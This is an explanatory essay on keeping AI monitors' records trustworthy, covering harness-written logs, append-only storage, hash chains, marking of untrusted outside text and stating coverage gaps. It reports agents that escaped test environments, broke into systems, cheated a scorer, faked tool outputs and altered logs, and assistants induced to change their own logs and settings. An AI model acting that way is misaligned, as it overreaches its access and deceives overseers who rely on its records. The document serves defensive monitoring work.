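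A confession also covers only what someone thought to ask about, whereas a chain of thought may reveal a problem nobody expected. When Barak and colleagues gave monitors confessions in the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, the monitors often did worse than with the chain of thought, though in some tests the confession helped. Many of those tests ask what influenced an answer, which isn't what the confessions were for. One clear advantage of confessions is that they still worked when the model wrote no reasoning. They may become more useful if more models behave like Astra.

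### Why Anthropic's classifier did better without the agent's words

Anthropic's approval classifier made worse decisions about overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and tool outputs, while OpenAI's monitors usually did best when they were given everything. These results may not conflict, because the two companies added different material and asked different questions about different cases.

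| | Anthropic's classifier | OpenAI's monitorability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Text added | The agent's messages, together with tool outputs | The chain of thought |
| Question | Did the user allow this action? | What influenced the model, how did it solve the problem, or did it misbehave? |
| Cases | Overeager actions | Tests built so that researchers could establish what the model did |

How much an AI system's account of itself counts as evidence may depend most on the question being asked. Whether the user allowed an action depends mainly on what the user wrote, and an agent that misread the request will repeat its mistake in its explanation and probably in its reasoning too. But a model's reasoning is one of the few places to look for evidence that it knew it was cheating, because that depends on the model itself.

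The type of text probably matters too. The follow-up questions showed that a model's reasoning could be more informative than its answers. Guan and colleagues also found a few cases during training in which text in a model's final answer fooled their monitors, though the text seemed to be aimed at the program that graded the answers.

Anthropic's other explanation was that a shorter record is easier to read. Its classifier has to make many quick decisions, whereas Guan and colleagues usually ran their monitor at a high reasoning setting. Extra text could distract the classifier even if none of it were persuasive.

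An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving one monitor the same recorded actions in different forms. Some of the actions should come from agents that were overeager or mistaken, and some from agents that knowingly broke a rule. The monitor would always see the user's request and the tool call. The agent's messages, its reasoning and the tool outputs would each be included or left out, giving eight versions of each action. In separate runs, the monitor would judge whether the user had allowed the action and whether the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

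If the type of text explains the conflict, the agent's reasoning should help the monitor and its messages should hurt, whichever question the monitor answers. If the question explains it, both kinds of text should help the monitor judge what the agent knew, but neither should help it judge what the user allowed. If the cases explain it, the same text should help the monitor judge deliberate misconduct but hurt when it judges honest mistakes. The researchers should also test the monitor with irrelevant text of the same length. If the irrelevant text does as much harm as the agent's messages, the messages are distracting the monitor rather than persuading it.

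The experiment would need a few hundred dangerous actions, many more than the 52 in Anthropic's test. It would also have to be repeated with new models, because a result from agents that can't control their reasoning might not hold for agents that can.

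## Who should write the records an AI monitor reads?

An AI monitor usually judges an agent from a log, a record of events such as tool calls and their outputs. If the agent can write to the log, or outsiders can get their own text into it, the log is a device-reported signal, like coordinates from a phone whose owner controls the software. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports experiments in which planted telemetry (automatic readings from computers) misled AI agents that manage computer systems.

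Suppose an agent deletes a folder of backups without permission. The log could mislead a monitor in several ways, which need different defences.

| Fault | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | The log records that the agent copied the folder | The harness writes the log, not the agent |
| Missing entry | The log contains nothing about the folder | The log states what it doesn't cover |
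| Entry altered later | Someone changes "deleted" to "read" | Append-only storage and a hash chain |
| True entry that misleads | The log accurately records a web page claiming that the user wants the backups gone | The harness marks outside text as untrusted |

### Recording by the harness

The harness can itself record the agent's tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, built a recorder that also covers other events, such as the harness shortening a long conversation, saving something to memory or restoring an earlier state. Each entry includes where the text came from and, for an action, which approval allowed it.

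These other events matter because information can disappear without anyone lying, as when Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops a user's restriction. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, programs that shortened conversations kept an average of 17% of users' restrictions.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their recorder on 240 runs and put a fault in half of them. The faults included dropping a user's restriction and reusing an old approval. Checks based on the full record caught 98.3% of the faulty runs and raised no false alarms. Checks based only on a log of tool calls caught 16.7%. Those based on a standard tracing format caught 23.3% and raised false alarms in 35% of the runs without faults.

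These results probably overstate how well the recorder works, because the same researchers chose the faults and decided what to record. They haven't tested it on live work. With only 120 honest runs, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. But the test shows how much a log of tool calls can leave out. Writing an entry typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond, so speed is not a good reason to record less.

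### What OpenAI's agents did to their records

In July 2026, agents got out of their isolated test environments while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI agents also changed evaluation settings on the company's computers, according to an OpenAI statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI #195*.

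METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what they found in about 1,300 transcripts. Many agents had obtained their answers by cheating and thought the automatic scorer would reject those answers if it detected the cheating, so they had a reason to falsify the record.

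The agents altered some logs of their actions, but the transcripts came from another source, and the investigators didn't see any agent succeed in editing that source. Keeping the main record out of the agents' reach seems to have worked, at least during that week.

Even so, agents deliberately produced false tool outputs in more than 96 transcripts (over 7%). The entries were false when they were recorded, so nobody had to edit the transcripts afterwards. A harness can accurately record what a tool returned, but the tool may be running on a machine that the agent has changed. The false outputs the investigators saw were all tests and easy to notice. The investigators could have missed subtler ones, so 7% is a minimum.

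Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and that most of their effort to deceive was aimed at the scorer. But a false entry meant for a scorer can also mislead a person who reads it.

### Append-only storage and separate credentials

Operating systems have long restricted which programs can change their security logs. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, argue that the software around an agent should treat the language model as an operating system treats an untrusted user. They tested the open-source assistants OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. In all but Nanobot, someone who could only send messages to the agent got its log altered within three attempts.

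Nanobot's log had no special protection, so Nanobot probably resisted because the researchers had turned on its sandbox. IronClaw's log was vulnerable with all four language models they tried, including GPT-5.5, so using a more capable model is not a substitute for restricting access to the log.

Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the harness write to the log, and that the storage be append-only or make tampering evident. They didn't build or test this design. Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. It would stop someone from later changing "deleted" to "read", but it wouldn't stop a program with write permission from adding a false entry. An attacker might also cause so many entries that the important ones are hard to find, a problem Shah and Kathrotia leave open.

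The append-only rule also fails if the agent can switch it off, so the harness needs its own login and keys, which the agent's commands can't use or read. Separate logins may not be enough on a shared system, because an administrator can often override the restrictions on other accounts. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster. It is safer to send each entry straight to a separate computer that the cluster's administrators don't control.

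### A hash chain in three entries

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. With a good one, nobody can feasibly find a different text that has the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

fingerprint of an entry = H(text of the entry, fingerprint of the previous entry)

The fingerprints in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

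| Entry | Original text | Stored fingerprint | Text after tampering | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00, opened reports | 3f | 14:00, opened reports | 3f |
| 2 | 14:01, deleted backups | a8 | 14:01, read backups | d1 |
| 3 | 14:02, finished task | 5c | 14:02, finished task | 90 |

If someone changes entry 2, a monitor that recalculates the entry's fingerprint gets d1, which doesn't match the stored a8. The forger could replace a8 with d1, but then entry 3 wouldn't match, because its fingerprint depends on a8. If the forger also replaces entry 3's stored fingerprint, 5c, with 90, the whole log is consistent again.

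To catch that forger, the monitor needs a copy of 5c stored where the forger can't change it, or a signature made with a key the forger doesn't have. The copy would also reveal that someone had deleted entry 3, which the monitor couldn't detect from the first two entries alone because they still match.

The chain protects an entry after the harness writes it but, like Tracker 17's tag, it doesn't make the entry true.

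*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that signs and chains the telemetry AI operations agents read, and regularly sends the latest fingerprint to separate storage. In 500 trials, He and Yu altered stored records, for example by changing data, removing records or cutting off the end, and the system detected every alteration. Sound cryptography should do this, so the result mainly shows that the software works as designed. The system can't detect a deletion that affects only records added since it last sent a fingerprint. It also relies on the program that writes the records to write accurate ones.

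### Outside text

A log may have to include text from strangers, such as a web page or an error message that repeats what a visitor typed. A hash chain preserves such text exactly, including any instructions hidden in it.

He and Yu keep this text apart from the main record, which contains structured facts such as a service's change from "ready" to "failed". An agent has to request the text separately and receives it marked as untrusted. They planted instructions in 50 trials with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The instructions misled the agent 39 times when it read ordinary text logs, but never when it used either version of their system.

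However, the agent opened the outside text in only two of the 50 trials with each version, so only those trials tested whether the marking worked. He and Yu acknowledge that marking reduces the risk but doesn't guarantee safety. Their result is much better evidence for keeping strangers' text out of the main record than for marking it.

The mark also has to come from the harness. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study where a planted line defeated a check that relied on source information inside a tool's output. Linking each output to the call the harness had actually made fixed this. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, recommends logging the source and fingerprint of each document an application retrieves so that investigators can notice unexpected changes. The recommendation does not come from a test.

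### Saying what the log doesn't cover

If a log contains no record of a deletion, the agent may not have deleted anything, or the recorder may have missed it. A system by He and Yu numbers its records so that a reader can tell when some are missing. It labels the answer to each query "complete", "gap", "truncated" or "tampered".

To test this, He and Yu asked agents 60 times whether a healthy service had failed during a fault in a neighbouring one. Agents wrongly blamed the healthy service 26.7% of the time with ordinary telemetry and never with the new system. In 30 other trials, He and Yu deliberately dropped data, and the system reported a gap or a truncated record every time.

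"Complete" here means only that the reader has every record the trusted software produced for that query. If an agent can act through an unrecorded channel, a complete log can still omit the action. Shah and Kathrotia list such channels as an unsolved problem too.

A log should therefore state which systems it covers and which monitors were running. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it wasn't running them on the evaluations in the July incident, so the lack of alerts was no evidence that the agents were behaving. OpenAI says the monitoring it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI could have improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI now requires the monitors for all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6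 Sol use tools.

People can also miss what a log does contain. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using an unauthorised message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was.

### When the records agree

The agents' fear of the scorer was mistaken. Some had read the test's public paper and code, which described a check on how an agent found its answer, and they warned others on the message board. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include that check. Many agents agreed about the scorer, but they were relying on the same wrong information.

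An AI monitor can mistake records that share a source for independent evidence. An agent's message, a tool's output and a dashboard may all show that the tests passed because all three depend on one results file. If the agent can edit that file, their agreement adds almost nothing, just as ten readings from one phone add almost nothing to a single reading. Before treating records as separate evidence, the monitor's designer should trace each one to its origin and find out who could have changed it.

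### The monitor's settings

A monitor also depends on settings that determine which events it records, what triggers an alert and who receives it. An agent that can change these settings doesn't need to falsify entries to evade the monitor. When Pirch and colleagues tried to get the four assistants to change their own configurations, OpenClaw and IronClaw did, while Nanobot and NemoClaw didn't. But NemoClaw's log was vulnerable, so protecting the settings doesn't necessarily protect the records.

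The agent should have no way to write to the monitor's records or settings, even if it needs to read some of them for its work. A written instruction not to change them is not enough. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents' instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness.

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey agents that run networks and computer systems, and call for independently enforced checks that become stricter as an agent gains authority. They find fairly strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations or act without approval.

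Even if the agent can't write to the records, the company that operates it might be able to change them. Shah and Kathrotia's design doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite the log. METR and Redwood Research relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Nothing in Greenblatt's summary suggests that OpenAI altered them, but outside investigators could have had trouble telling if it had.

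A company could make later changes to the record detectable by giving an outside body the latest fingerprint every day. As with Simmons's treaty sensors, neither side could secretly rewrite the record on its own. The company could still leave something out before calculating the fingerprint, so the outside body would also need a way to check what the harness was recording.
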